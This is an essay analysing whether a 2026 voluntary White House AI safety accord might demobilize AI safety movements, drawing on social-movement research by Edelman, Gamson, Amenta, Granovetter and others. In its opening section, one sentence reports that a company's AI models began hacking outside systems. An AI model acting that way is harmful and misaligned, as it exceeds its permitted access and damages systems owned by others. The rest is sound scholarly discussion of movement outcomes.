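# Symbolic AI agreements and the demobilization of safety movements

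## What counts as a symbolic agreement, and what counts as demobilization?

On 29 September 2026, after months of public alarm about artificial intelligence (AI), President Donald Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed a one-page voluntary accord on safety at the White House. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the job as done, as Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and signed the accord, called it only "a start". People have worried for decades that agreements like this, which set out aims but do little to compel anyone to meet them, calm the public and lead the campaigns behind them to wind down, while nothing else changes. The question is whether that really happens, and whether it is happening to the AI safety movement.

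### The AI safety movement

In *The Political Consequences of Social Movements*, a review of sociology research, Amenta, Caren and colleagues (2010) define a political movement as people and organisations that mobilize ordinary citizens for sustained political action, in order to overcome a lack of power and change society through the state. Their definition includes lobbying, lawsuits and press conferences as well as marches. It excludes public opinion, which they treat as a separate force, and business lobbies, whose members do not lack power.

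By that standard Amodei is not part of the movement, although Basu describes him as the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing development. He runs one of the companies the movement wants governments to restrain. Company staff are harder to classify, because some press for caution where outsiders can't see it. Basu mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

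The organised part of the movement is fairly small. PauseAI recruits volunteers and stages protests on several continents. PauseAI US, which is separately led, combines grassroots organising with lobbying, and StopAI uses civil disobedience. Humans in Control, which Vael Gates founded in January 2026, hopes to make AI safeguards a meaningful issue in the 2028 American election, according to *Announcing Humans in Control*. Research and advocacy bodies such as the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and the Center for AI Safety also campaign. Popular online video creators lead Team Human's petition, *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, and the Center for AI Safety has promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

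These groups have a wider set of allies with concerns of their own. The organisations behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Parents RISE! and the Progressive Democrats of America, alongside PauseAI and ControlAI. The Pro-Human AI Coalition includes more than 50 organisations on four continents.

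Their demands overlap but differ. PauseAI US opposes building superhuman AI until people understand how to control it. The Team Human statement calls for a global slowdown through international agreements. Humans in Control wants a verifiable international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control. Guardrails Action presses candidates for office to commit to safety regulations (Gold, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*, 2026). *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide for the American broadcaster NPR, describes a range of competing voices in a debate that others see as having two sides.

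One agreement can satisfy part of the movement and leave the rest unsatisfied. An outside audit of a company, for example, may please a group that wants oversight but does nothing for a group that wants a slowdown. Several of these groups are also campaigning for an agreement, so the danger depends on how much an agreement requires, not on agreement as such.

### From symbolic to substantive

A symbolic agreement is a declaration, pledge or accord that states an aim but has no enforcer, penalty, deadline or budget that would make it happen. Substantive change is a change in what governments or companies do, which people outside can check. These are the ends of a scale, and most real agreements fall somewhere between them. Five questions help to place one:

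1. Who must act? "Developers should take care" obliges nobody in particular. "Every company that trains a model above a given size" does.
2. By when? Without a date, no one can ever show that a signatory has broken its word. It is always still working on it.
3. Who checks? The answer may be nobody, the signatory itself, an auditor that the signatory hires, or an inspector with a legal right to enter.
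4. What happens to a signatory that fails? The range runs from embarrassment to fines, lawsuits and the loss of a licence.
5. What pays for it? Inspectors need salaries, and a duty without a budget often lapses quietly.

The ban on job discrimination in the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 does well on most of these. It bound employers above a set size, it took effect a year after enactment, courts could order back pay, and Congress funded a new agency, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Amenta and colleagues add that the agency gave the civil rights movement further resources and legitimacy. But enforcement was weak at first, because the commission could not sue employers itself until Congress granted it that power in 1972.

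The White House accord is much closer to the symbolic end. It has named signatories and a role for outside auditors, but Trump called it "morally binding". Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

The five questions are for assessing a text as it stands on the day of signing. They cannot show what happens afterwards, since a government may neglect a strict law and a company may honour a vague promise. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) noted that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps in some form, or had promised them before. A company can fully keep such a pledge without changing its conduct. Measuring an agreement's effect means comparing conduct before and after it,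 which belongs mostly to the study of implementation, the stage at which governments and companies do or do not put rules, money, inspection and penalties in place.

### Edelman's argument

The fear about weak agreements is that they do harm by making a problem look handled, rather than simply being useless. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a foreign-policy think tank, raised this concern when it warned of symbolic measures in AI governance that obscure deeper, unresolved issues. The American political scientist Murray Edelman gave the classic account of how this could happen.

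Edelman (1960), in *Symbols and Political Quiescence*, began with business regulation. Congress had repeatedly passed laws against abuses when an angry public demanded them, but the regulated firms had kept most of what they cared about, and the public seldom protested. The usual explanation was apathy, which Edelman disliked because it is a state of mind that nobody can observe. He asked instead what conditions accompany quiescence, the absence of protest, which an observer can record.

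Edelman's answer depends on two things that people can want from politics. Some want resources, meaning money, goods, or the freedom to act as they please. Others want a sign that somebody has a threat under control. Small, organised groups with precise information tend to pursue resources. They know which clause, rate or exemption they need, and they stay involved while officials write the details. Large, unorganised publics have vaguer information and a good deal of anxiety, and they stop pressing once the passage of a law relieves it. The organised groups then collect the tangible benefits with little opposition, and the law stays on the books as a reassurance. If Edelman is right, publicity is a bad guide to a law's content, because the most celebrated laws may be those that move the fewest resources.

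The argument reappeared as a chapter of Edelman's 1964 book, *The Symbolic Uses of Politics*, which widened it into a general account of politics as a symbolic form. *The State as a Provider of Symbolic Outputs* (Edelman, 1973) examined the social psychology through which government actions shape what people believe and do. *The Language of Participation and the Language of Resistance* (Edelman, 1975) examined how low-status groups deal with authorities. Edelman argued that a group grows quiet when words and gestures define those dealings as joint participation in policy, and that defining the same dealings as conflict does not have this calming effect. A seat on an advisory board could therefore pacify a movement as well as a law could.

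Edelman inferred the calming effect from his reading of regulatory history, in which laws delivered little and the public stayed quiet. But people may have stayed quiet because they thought a modest improvement was enough, or because they had no practical way to object. The idea is also easy to apply too widely. Econlib's *a must read* (2010), a blog post by an admirer of Edelman, used "symbolic reassurance" for Elizabeth Warren, who was then setting up a federal consumer bureau with powers to write rules and penalise firms. If the phrase covers that, it covers nearly any popular reform. Asking the five questions first gives some protection against this kind of overuse.

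Edelman was describing a quiet, unorganised public that does not read the details of agreements, whereas the AI safety movement has staff who spend most of their time doing so. On the night of the signing, Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026) was already describing the pledge as nonbinding and reporting that calls for stronger action persisted. Applied to AI, his argument is therefore mainly a prediction about the millions who are worried but unorganised, and much less clearly about the few who run the campaigns.

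### Counting demobilization

Demobilization is a fall in a movement's participants, members, money, active groups or pressure on decision-makers. Like quiescence, it must be countable, so disappointment and weariness do not qualify until people act on them. Core activists, sympathisers and officials need separate counts, because one can rise while another falls.

Core activists give regular time or run the organisations. Their numbers can be tiny. *One year of PauseAI UK* estimates that about 20 volunteers spend more than three hours a month on work behind the scenes, and that perhaps 100 people take part fairly reliably when the group asks. Five resignations would remove a quarter of that working core without showing up in a national poll. Money matters at this level too. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026) wrote on 25 November that grassroots groups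 have had far less funding than other parts of the AI safety field. Gates is a former organiser appealing for donations, and much of the post is the groups' own descriptions of themselves. A shortage at one point in time also doesn't show demobilization, which is a decline and has to be measured by comparing different dates.

Sympathisers agree with the cause and occasionally do something small for it. Scripps News' *Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies* (2026) put one such group in the millions two weeks before the accord. Signature totals are nearly useless for detecting decline because people rarely withdraw their signatures. Better measures would be new signatures per week, small donations, attendance, or the share of voters who rank AI among their main concerns. The creators behind Team Human claim more than 300 million subscribers, but that is the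 size of their audience and doesn't show how many of them will do anything for the cause.

Demobilization also involves officials, because movements put pressure on them through letters, meetings, hearings, lawsuits and threats at the ballot box. Eight days after the accord, Gold reported, Guardrails Action warned politicians that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety regulations. An observer can count such warnings and the bills, sponsors, hearings and replies that officials produce in response. The responses may drop while the warnings hold steady, so a movement can lose influence without losing members. For example, a legislator who accepts Sacks's statement that the companies are "accepting responsibility" may shelve a bill despite receiving as many letters as before.

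### Three claims in one

"Symbolic agreements demobilize movements" sounds like one proposition. It contains three, and each can be false while the others hold:

1. The agreement lowers mobilization below what it would otherwise have been.
2. The fall comes before implementation.
3. The fall makes implementation less likely.

Demobilization is a concern only if it happens before governments have carried out their promises, because a movement that disbands afterward has finished its work. But "before" is hard to define when an agreement sets no deadline for implementation, as is the case with the agreements at issue here.

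The claim about consequences needs its own argument, because movement research alone does not establish it. Amenta and colleagues report that protest has most influence early, when it puts an issue on the agenda. If so, smaller crowds after a signing might do little harm, provided that a few lawyers and lobbyists stay to follow the details. But Amenta and colleagues also find that secure implementation makes lasting benefits more likely, and somebody has to press for it. Losing three policy specialists could therefore undo the agreement's promise, even if losing nine-tenths of the marchers would not.

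### Why the claims are hard to test

Protest waves fade whether or not governments sign an agreement. People tire, money runs out and newspapers turn to other stories. Governments also tend to sign when protest peaks, because that is when they face the most pressure to negotiate. Any later measurement of protest will therefore probably be lower.

Some invented numbers show the difficulty. Suppose 5,000 people a month join a movement's protests at the peak, governments sign an agreement, and six months later the figure is 2,000. Let *N* be the turnout at six months if nobody had signed. Then:

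observed fall = (5,000 − *N*) + (*N* − 2,000)

Only the bracket on the right is due to the agreement. If *N* is 2,000, the agreement had no effect. If *N* is 3,500, it caused half of the fall. If *N* is 1,000, it kept 1,000 people protesting who would otherwise have stopped. The attendance records are the same in all three cases, and nobody observes *N*.

In real cases, a movement's growth or decline after a weak agreement is hard to interpret because several things happen at once. In the week before the White House accord, as Rugaber and colleagues reported, the United States and China agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, and the day before it OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Congressional elections were five weeks off, so Guardrails Action had reason to write to candidates with or without an accord. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott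 and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, covered both the accord and the launch of Team Human. The launch is weak evidence of defiance, because a campaign with so many well-known creators must have taken time to prepare.

Implementation poses a similar problem. Amenta and colleagues point out that the people a movement speaks for may gain things the movement did not cause. For example, after the protesters have left, a company might keep its promise to adopt outside audits only because investors insist on them.

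To produce better evidence, researchers have to estimate *N*. They can look at a similar movement that won no agreement, or tell some people about an agreement and leave others uninformed. Failing that, they need counts frequent enough to show whether the decline had already begun when the leaders signed.

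## What did Gamson and Amenta find about movements and their gains?

Sociologists who study protest usually pick famous movements, most of which have won something. Kolb notes in *Protest and Opportunities* that in-depth studies of failed movements are very rare. But estimating how often campaigners end up with recognition and little else requires a sample that includes failures. The American sociologist William Gamson drew such a sample for *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), and researchers have argued about it ever since.

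### Gamson's 53 challengers

Gamson studied what he called challengers, organised groups that press for change from outside the circle of accepted political actors. He drew a random sample from a list of hundreds that had operated in the United States between 1800 and 1945, and ended up with 53. They ranged from trade unions to the League of American Wheelmen, an association of cyclists who wanted better roads. His team answered the same questions about every group, relying on historians' books wherever they could. In Williams, Gamson and Tilly's *Three Perspectives on Three Books* (1981), Gamson acknowledged that treating the groups this way "ripped each from its historical context".

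Two of the questions settled a group's outcome. The political scientist Marco Giugni quotes Gamson's definitions in a review of the field, *The outcomes of social movements* (Giugni, 1994). One question was about acceptance: did the group's antagonists come to treat it as a valid spokesman for a legitimate set of interests? Gamson looked for signs such as consultation, negotiation, formal recognition, or places for the group's members inside the antagonist's own organisation. The other was about new advantages: did the people the group spoke for gain anything during the challenge or its aftermath? Together, the answers give four possible outcomes:

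| | Most or all of the new advantages sought | Few or none |
|---|---|---|
| **Antagonists accepted the group** | Full response: 20 groups | Co-optation: 5 groups |
| **Antagonists did not accept it** | Preemption: 6 groups | Collapse: 22 groups |

By this count, 26 of the 53 groups, or 49 percent, won new advantages. Fuller, who reviewed the evidence on nonviolent action, also gives 49 percent and says it is the share of groups that achieved most or all of what they sought.

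A symbolic agreement is co-optation, in Gamson's terms, if it gives a movement's leaders acceptance but wins no new advantages for the people they represent. For example, a government might put the leaders on an advisory board and borrow some of their language without changing its policies. Co-optation happened to 5 of the 53 groups in Gamson's sample, about 9 percent. Most groups that won acceptance also won new advantages (20 of 25), compared with 6 of the 28 that did not win acceptance.

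Those numbers are only somewhat reassuring for campaigners, because they include just five cases of co-optation. Even if the 53 groups are a representative sample, the true rate could be anywhere between about 4 and 20 percent. The sample also contains a large proportion of trade unions, as Giugni notes in summarising Gamson's critics. An employer who recognises a union normally signs a contract with it that covers pay or hours, so acceptance and new advantages tend to come together. Advocacy groups have no such contract, and officials give up almost nothing by inviting them to meetings for years, so co-optation may well be more common among them than Gamson's figure suggests.

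How Gamson dated his cases is a bigger difficulty. He treated a challenge as over when the group disbanded, when it stopped campaigning, or when its main antagonists accepted it. His account of an accepted group's campaigning therefore stops just when acceptance might begin to weaken it. The study estimates how often groups won recognition without gains, but it does not show whether recognition led members to stop campaigning.

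Many symbolic agreements don't involve co-optation. No campaign group signed the White House accord, for example. If a movement folded after such an agreement, Gamson would have to classify it as a collapse, along with groups that everyone had ignored. His scheme has no category for an announcement that looks like a gain to supporters but turns out to be empty.

### What went with success, and Goldstone's objection

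According to Giugni's *Was It Worth the Effort?* (1998), Gamson also found that groups with a single demand were more successful than groups with several. Groups did better if they offered selective incentives, which are rewards available only to people who take part. Successful groups also tended to be bureaucratic and centralised, and to avoid splitting into factions. Other researchers later reanalysed the data with more sophisticated statistics and mostly agreed. They also found that groups did better if they were not trying to displace their antagonists.

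Gamson thought readers had oversimplified his findings on violence. Fewer than 30 percent of his groups had any violent encounters. Those that fought did slightly better than average, while those that were attacked and did not fight back all failed. He refused to conclude that violence works. In the 1981 paper, he argued that groups turn to violence out of impatience and rising confidence, which would mean that some of them were already on their way to winning.

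The sociologist Jack Goldstone made the most serious attack on the study in 1980. He reanalysed Gamson's data and concluded that success depended on a broad national crisis, and that a group's organisation and tactics had no effect. He based this on a model of how successes fall over time, in which neither factor affected their timing. Gamson replied that Goldstone had concentrated on technique and lost sight of both the theoretical argument and the actual groups. Other sociologists joined the debate, which was never settled. In 1992 Frey and two co-authors repeated the analysis on three versions of the data: Gamson's original, one with changes that Goldstone had suggested, and one with changes of their own. They found that factions and displacement goals still affected whether groups won new advantages. But they also thought Goldstone had a point, as Giugni reports, and called for a model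 that included both strategy and circumstances.

The dispute bears on how much a movement loses when it demobilizes. If Gamson is right, a group that cuts its staff and splits after a symbolic agreement has lost the staff and unity that win gains. Goldstone's view implies a smaller loss, as long as someone is left to press the demand in the next crisis.

Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward, who studied poor people's movements, took a third view, that movements do best when they avoid building strong organisations, because disruption is what frightens governments into concessions. Governments then usually withdraw the concessions once the turmoil subsides. On this account, movements lose a great deal by demobilizing, and a well-run organisation does not protect them. Giugni reviewed the many tests of this idea, most of them on American riots and welfare spending, and found no clear answer.

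### Why Amenta dropped "success"

The sociologist Edwin Amenta studied the American old-age pension movement, which lost its main fight but seems to have helped old people anyway. Such cases are hard to fit into Gamson's scheme. In the 2010 review, Amenta and colleagues grant that Gamson's standard works well when a movement has one big goal, such as votes for women. It works badly for a group with far-reaching aims, which may fail to get its programme and still win substantial benefits for its constituents. A group may also get exactly what it asked for and find that it makes little difference, or provoke repression and end up worse off than if it had simply failed.

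They replaced the concept of success with that of collective benefits, which are gains that reach the whole group a movement represents, including people who never joined, whether or not anyone adopted the movement's own programme. Pensions are one example, and a more respectful official name for the group also counts.

Amenta and colleagues rank the collective benefits that movements can win. The highest are changes that give a group lasting leverage over politics, above all the right to vote, because they make all its later campaigning more productive. Most movements aim lower, at policies that officials administer routinely and that continue to provide benefits until they are repealed. Lower still is the one-time symbolic benefit "designed mainly to reassure an audience of voters or other bystanders". A symbolic agreement falls into this last group. By this measure it may be worth slightly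 more than nothing, but its main audience is people outside the movement.

Amenta and colleagues also lost interest in acceptance, because democratic governments now recognise almost any organisation that approaches them. If so, a meeting with a minister is weaker evidence of progress than it was for a nineteenth-century union. They prefer to ask whether challengers gain positions inside the state, by election or appointment, since people in those positions can sometimes deliver benefits. They advise care even then, because a government can put a pensioner on a commission without appointing anybody from the pension movement.

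The collective benefit standard is fairer to movements than Gamson's, but harder to apply. A researcher can compare a group's demand with the law to see whether the group got what it demanded. To credit a movement with a collective benefit, the researcher also has to rule out other causes.

### The four stages

Amenta and other researchers divide policymaking into four stages: getting officials to take up an issue (agenda setting), deciding what a bill will contain (content), getting enough votes for it (passage), and carrying it out (implementation). A movement can influence one stage and have no effect on the next. For example, it may get a hearing for a strong bill and then see legislators weaken it before the vote.

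Amenta and colleagues concluded that protest works best at the agenda stage, partly because one study found that environmental protests influenced whether Congress held hearings. This is probably because marches quickly draw attention to an ignored issue. A crowd cannot easily tell a committee how to word a clause, and influencing the later stages is easier for people who can draft text, testify, sue, or defeat a legislator in an election.

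This finding should be treated with some caution. Researchers have studied protest far more than lobbying, lawsuits or election work, which act slowly and are harder to trace. Amenta and colleagues tabulated articles on 54 movements, and only 6 of those movements had any analysis of how influence varied by legislative stage. Results also depend on what researchers measure. Kolb describes two studies of the civil rights movement's effect on equal employment policy. Burstein counted how many legislators sponsored the bills and found that protest made no difference. Santoro scored how comprehensive the bills were and found that protest had a strong effect, which suggests that protesters can also influence content.

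A symbolic agreement is typically a gain at the agenda stage, when leaders have admitted that there is a problem but have not yet made most of the decisions about a remedy. There is less research on those later decisions, although Kenneth Andrews's work on civil rights groups in Mississippi is an important exception.

A movement that stays large may still struggle at the later stages, because what attracts members can put off everyone else. In the 1920s the Ku Klux Klan recruited by dividing the country into "us" and "them", and Amenta and colleagues cite research showing that this message reduced the Klan's influence on elections. Similarly, an organisation built to enrol people and collect dues may have nobody who can answer a senator's question about tax.

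### Political mediation

In Amenta's theory of political mediation, a movement's effect depends on the officials and parties it has to work through. Politicians help a movement when they think it will help or hurt something they want, such as re-election, a larger coalition or a bigger budget for their agency. The same march can therefore lead to a law in one year but not in another.

According to the theory, limited or even symbolic protest may be enough if the governing party is sympathetic and the relevant agency is competent and friendly. If either condition is missing, the movement has to be more assertive, by which Amenta and colleagues mean that it has to threaten something officials value, usually their jobs. They observe that politicians are much less afraid of protesters occupying their offices than of voters removing them from office.

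For sweeping national change in the United States, they list five conditions that a movement will probably need at once. The party balance must be favourable, and the issue must already be on the agenda. The movement must also be large and well organised, make claims that both elites and the public find credible, and have a believable way to punish opponents and help friends at elections. Movements commonly fail because they lack one of these, which explains why even a very large movement can have little lasting effect.

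The evidence for some form of mediation looks strong. Amenta and colleagues reviewed 45 articles that leading sociology journals published between 2001 and 2009. For 50 of the 54 movements covered, researchers had found at least one positive effect on politics, and in 47 of those 50 the size of the effect varied with another factor, most often the party situation. But 31 of the 54 cases came from five very large American movement families, so smaller movements might look different. Journals may also prefer to publish positive results. The theory is also hard to test, because someone can always blame a failure on an unfavourable circumstance. To test it, researchers have to name the circumstances in advance and then compare places or periods that differ in them.

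Under mediation, the pressure a movement needs after a symbolic agreement depends on who is in office. If the officials who signed it want to act and have a capable agency, a modest group may be enough to see the promise kept. If they signed to make a problem go away, the movement needs its full strength, including its ability to affect elections.

### The Townsend Plan

Amenta's main case shows in more detail what happens to a movement after a partial concession. In 1933 Francis Townsend, a retired California doctor, proposed that the government pay $200 a month to every American over 60. This was more than double the average full-time wage. Recipients would have to give up work and spend the money within the month, and a tax on sales would pay for it. Old people joined local Townsend clubs, and the organisation gained nearly a million members in 1934, in the middle of the Depression.

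The Townsend movement did not put old-age poverty on the agenda by itself. President Franklin Roosevelt appointed a committee to design a social security programme in June 1934, when the Townsend clubs were still new. But the clubs' growth made it hard for Congress to drop the subject of old age.

The plan did badly at the content stage. Amenta and colleagues describe recruiters who were often at odds with the organisation's understaffed lobbyists in Washington, and representatives who could not give Congress coherent testimony. The $200 figure had brought in members, but opponents now used it to turn the public against the organisation's bill, even though that bill offered much smaller pensions.

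Congress passed Roosevelt's programme instead, and he signed the Social Security Act in August 1935. It created a contributory pension for workers, with the first monthly payments due in 1942. It also offered to match what states paid old people already in need, up to $15 a month each. The Townsend Plan had failed by Gamson's measure, but Suh (2012), in *Intricacies of Social Movement Outcome Research and Beyond*, treats the Act as a collective benefit that came partly in response to the movement's cause.

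The Townsend clubs kept growing in the autumn of 1935, when they should have emptied if partial concessions end movements. By early 1936 the organisation had about two million members, roughly twice the number it had gained in 1934. The gap between $15 and $200 gave its organisers an easy argument, and so did the delay in funding. Congress had adjourned in August without providing money for the new law, and the first federal grants for old-age assistance did not go out until February 1936.

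Membership fell steeply later in 1936. That spring a House committee had held hostile hearings on the organisation's finances, and Robert Clements, who had founded it with Townsend, had resigned. The scandal is the obvious explanation, but federal money was also beginning to reach old people in the same months, so some members may have left because they needed the plan less. The two causes can't be separated using national totals. Either way, the drop came after the money began to arrive, which does not fit the idea that a promise on paper was enough to make people leave the movement. The clubs recovered some strength in the late 1930s, and in 1939 the House voted on a Townsend bill, rejecting it by 302 to 97.

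The organisation had meanwhile begun endorsing candidates for Congress and the state legislatures, which was a better use of its members than testimony. Amenta and his co-authors compared states and found that Townsend organising increased the chance that endorsed candidates would win, and that endorsed legislators, once in office, significantly increased spending on old-age programmes. Senators' votes on a major pension bill also depended partly on the movement's electoral work. States decided how much to pay under the Act's assistance programme, so the movement influenced the Act's implementation as well as new laws. The plan's message hardly changed in these years while its influence varied widely, as political mediation would predict.

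The Social Security Act was a much firmer concession than a symbolic agreement. It had an agency, set formulas and, eventually, a budget, and any Townsend club member could compare the payment with the demand. A promise to develop a technology responsibly includes no figure that supporters can check in this way, so the growth of the clubs after August 1935 is poor evidence that a movement would also grow after a vaguer promise.

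## How could a promise on paper shrink a movement?

Social scientists have described at least five ways a vague promise could weaken a movement. Supporters may conclude that the matter is settled, the public may lose interest, or allies in office may stop working on the issue. Officials may keep the leaders busy with meetings, and companies may offer just enough to make a campaign for a law seem not worth the effort. Several of these can happen at once, but they leave different evidence, and some can happen even if no one is fooled.

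### Supporters think the matter is settled

Edelman's idea, applied to people who have already joined, is that supporters hear that leaders have signed something, assume the danger is under control, and stay home. Committed people may be harder to satisfy, but a protest can lose most of its crowd even when the agreement satisfies almost nobody, for a reason that the American sociologist Mark Granovetter worked out.

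*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) studies choices that depend on how many other people have already made them, such as joining a riot, going on strike or walking out of a boring lecture. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must act before the benefits of joining exceed the costs for that person. For a rioter, the main cost is the risk of arrest, which falls as the crowd grows.

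Imagine 100 people in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts alone, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have joined.

Now suppose the government signs an agreement that satisfies only the person with threshold 20, raising that person's threshold to 30. At the next protest, the 20 people with thresholds 0 to 19 still join. The next most willing person has a threshold of 21 and sees only 20 protesters, so she stays out, and so does everybody behind her. Turnout falls from 100 to 20, although 99 people have not changed their views.

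Granovetter's general rule is r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], where r(t) is the share of the group that has joined by time t and F(x) is the share whose thresholds are x or lower. The crowd stops growing when r = F(r). In the example, this happens at 20 percent because only 20 percent of the group have thresholds of 20 percent or lower.

A crowd that has already assembled is harder to break up. If all 100 people are in the square when the news arrives, the person whose threshold has risen to 30 still sees 99 others and stays. But if that person goes home for good, the crowd unravels. The person with threshold 99 now sees only 98 others and leaves, then the person with threshold 98 leaves, and so on until only the same 20 remain. Granovetter called this a "reverse bandwagon". Movements have to assemble their crowds again for every march, so they risk both failing to gather a crowd and losing one that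 has gathered.

The example also depends on its exact distribution of thresholds. If there were two people at each threshold from 0 to 49, all 100 would still join after the same change in one person. Granovetter did not try to explain people's thresholds, so his model cannot show that an agreement raises them. Some agreements may lower them by raising expectations.

If supporters are dropping out because the agreement reassures them, surveys should find more of them saying that the government has the problem under control. People who have heard of the agreement should drop out at a higher rate than people who have not, and equal rates would count against this explanation. Occasional marchers should drop out before regular ones.

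A sudden drop in turnout proves little by itself. Granovetter calculated that if crowds of 100 gathered at random from a large population with evenly spread thresholds, nobody would be willing to start in 37 percent of cases, and in another 14 percent one person would start and nobody would follow. Two protests a month apart could therefore look very different even if nothing happened in between. He also warned against inferring people's opinions from turnout, since two nearly identical crowds can behave in opposite ways.

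### Public attention moves on

People may also drift away without forming any view of the agreement. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that American public attention to domestic problems usually passes through five stages:

1. **Pre-problem.** Conditions are bad and some experts are alarmed, but most people haven't noticed.
2. **Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.** Dramatic events make the public anxious and, at the same time, confident that society can solve the problem fairly soon. Downs put this confidence down partly to public pressure on politicians to claim that every problem has a solution.
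3. **Realising the cost.** People gradually learn that a solution would be expensive and would require sacrifices from large groups, because the problem comes from arrangements that benefit somebody.
4. **Gradual decline.** Some people become discouraged, others find the subject threatening and avoid thinking about it, and others get bored. By this time another issue is usually in the stage of alarmed discovery.
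5. **Post-problem.** The issue gets little attention, with occasional revivals.

The cycle can run without an agreement, but an agreement might speed it up, because journalists can treat a signing ceremony as the end of the story, and the later arguments about audit standards are much duller. If leaders sign during the period of enthusiasm, the public may also never discuss what people would have to give up for a real remedy.

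Downs thought only some problems go through the cycle. The most likely ones cause suffering to a minority, come from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and are not, or are no longer, exciting in themselves. He gave the example of city riots, which held the public's attention while television showed them every night. Interest in the underlying problems fell sharply once the riots stopped, or once the media stopped covering them so heavily.

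Downs also noticed that institutions set up while the public is interested in a problem can outlast that interest. The American government set up the Office of Economic Opportunity during its "War on Poverty" in the 1960s, and the office was still running programmes after poverty had faded as a public issue. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, pointed out that Downs had not made clear whether governments respond before or after interest begins to fade. The order matters because an agency that already exists will not close itself down when people lose interest. A symbolic agreement creates no such agency, so the same loss of interest would do more damage after one than after a law with a budget.

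Peters and Hogwood tested the cycle by counting 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. These changes came in waves. For example, 61 percent of the changes in defence happened in the 1940s, and 67 percent of those in environmental policy between 1970 and mid-1982. The waves came during or just after the peak of public concern.

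But in the policy areas where Peters and Hogwood could make the comparison, activity averaged 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before it. That figure is probably a little high, because the "1930s" in their data lasted less than seven years and the "1970s" more than twelve. It also includes reorganisations that may not have helped anybody. Even so, it is evidence against the idea that governments drop a problem when the public loses interest.

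To show that an agreement caused a loss of attention, a researcher would need to show that news coverage and online searches fell faster after the signing than they did for a similar issue without an agreement. Recruitment and donations should also fall, even among people who consider the agreement worthless. This explanation does not fit an agreement whose review meetings keep bringing reporters back.

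### Allies in office stop work

Movements often depend on a few officials, such as the legislator who sponsors a bill or the committee chair who schedules a hearing. According to political mediation theory, these officials help when it serves their own purposes, and a symbolic agreement lets them take credit with little effort. An official who has announced a success will find it awkward to argue that much more is necessary. The bill then loses its sponsor, and the campaigners lose their best chance of winning. The movement's members may stop campaigning, even if they're as worried as ever, because nobody in power is listening.

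Allies can also quieten a movement by staying friendly. The sociologist Pablo Lapegna did 12 months of fieldwork with a peasant movement in Argentina, the Movimiento Campesino de Formosa. In 2003 herbicides fell on families in the settlement of Monte Azul, and the movement protested. *Lapegna 2013* (2014), reading notes by jbaznotes, recounts that the same thing happened in Monte Azul and Moreno in 2009, but nobody protested. The governments at the time were generally sympathetic to protest movements, so fear of repression is not an obvious explanation.

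In *Social Movements and Patronage Politics*, Lapegna attributes the silence to "dual pressure". The movement's members were poor and took part both to claim their rights and to get things they needed to live on, which put pressure on local leaders from below. The leaders got these resources through alliances with national politicians, and those alliances created pressure from above that led them not to organise protests. The protests could therefore stop even if nobody believed the herbicide problem was over.

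The members were getting real help, so the case is not a pure example of a promise on paper. In *Genetically modified soybeans, agrochemical exposure, and everyday forms of peasant collaboration*, Lapegna gives a closer example, arguing that official recognition of peasant movements and the authorities' public gestures discouraged protest. His explanation also depends on members needing material support from their organisation. Volunteers with other incomes would put far less pressure on their leaders, although the leaders might still feel they owed something to a friendly minister.

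The order of events is the best evidence. If a movement shrinks because its legislative allies pull back, bill sponsorships and hearings should fall before membership does. If membership falls while allies are still pushing their bills, or if allies use the agreement to argue for a stronger law, that would point to another cause.

### Recognition takes up the leaders' time

The theory of co-optation goes back to the American sociologist Philip Selznick and his 1949 book *TVA and the Grass Roots*. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and developed a poor farming region, needed to get along with powerful local interests, so it brought some of them into its decision-making. Selznick used "co-optation" to mean absorbing outsiders to avert a threat to an organisation. He distinguished between sharing actual power and sharing only its public signs and administrative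 chores. In the Tennessee Valley, the farm interests received actual power, and the agency changed its policies to suit them.

Later writers on protest usually use "cooptation" to mean only the empty kind. Gamson used it for acceptance without new advantages, and Holdo and Bengtsson define it in almost the same way in *Non-Cooptation as Strategy*. In their account, challengers who accept such an arrangement stop looking independent, lose their legitimacy and become politically irrelevant.

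The simplest way an agreement could shrink a movement is by using up its volunteers' time. PauseAI UK has a core of about 20 volunteers who each give more than three hours a month, which adds up to at least 60 hours. If a government asked the group to comment on a technical document, and the reading, drafting and meetings took 30 hours, that would use up to half of the month's hours. Most of that time would come out of recruiting and organising.

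The group's demands may then soften, because a delegate who wants to be invited back has a reason to ask for things the other participants might accept. After a year or two, the group's public position may have moved towards the government's, and members who joined for the original demand would have less reason to stay.

Co-optation usually takes a long time. *A Stage Model of Social Movement Co-optation* (Coy and Hedeen, 2005) traces the American community mediation movement, which arose in the late 1970s to let neighbours settle disputes without slow and expensive courts. Its supporters also cared about social justice, volunteering and local control. Over the next quarter of a century, the movement became an established institution with close ties to the court system. The paper divides this co-optation into four stages. Such a process could explain a movement's slow decline over a decade,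 but not why it shrinks in the month after a signing.

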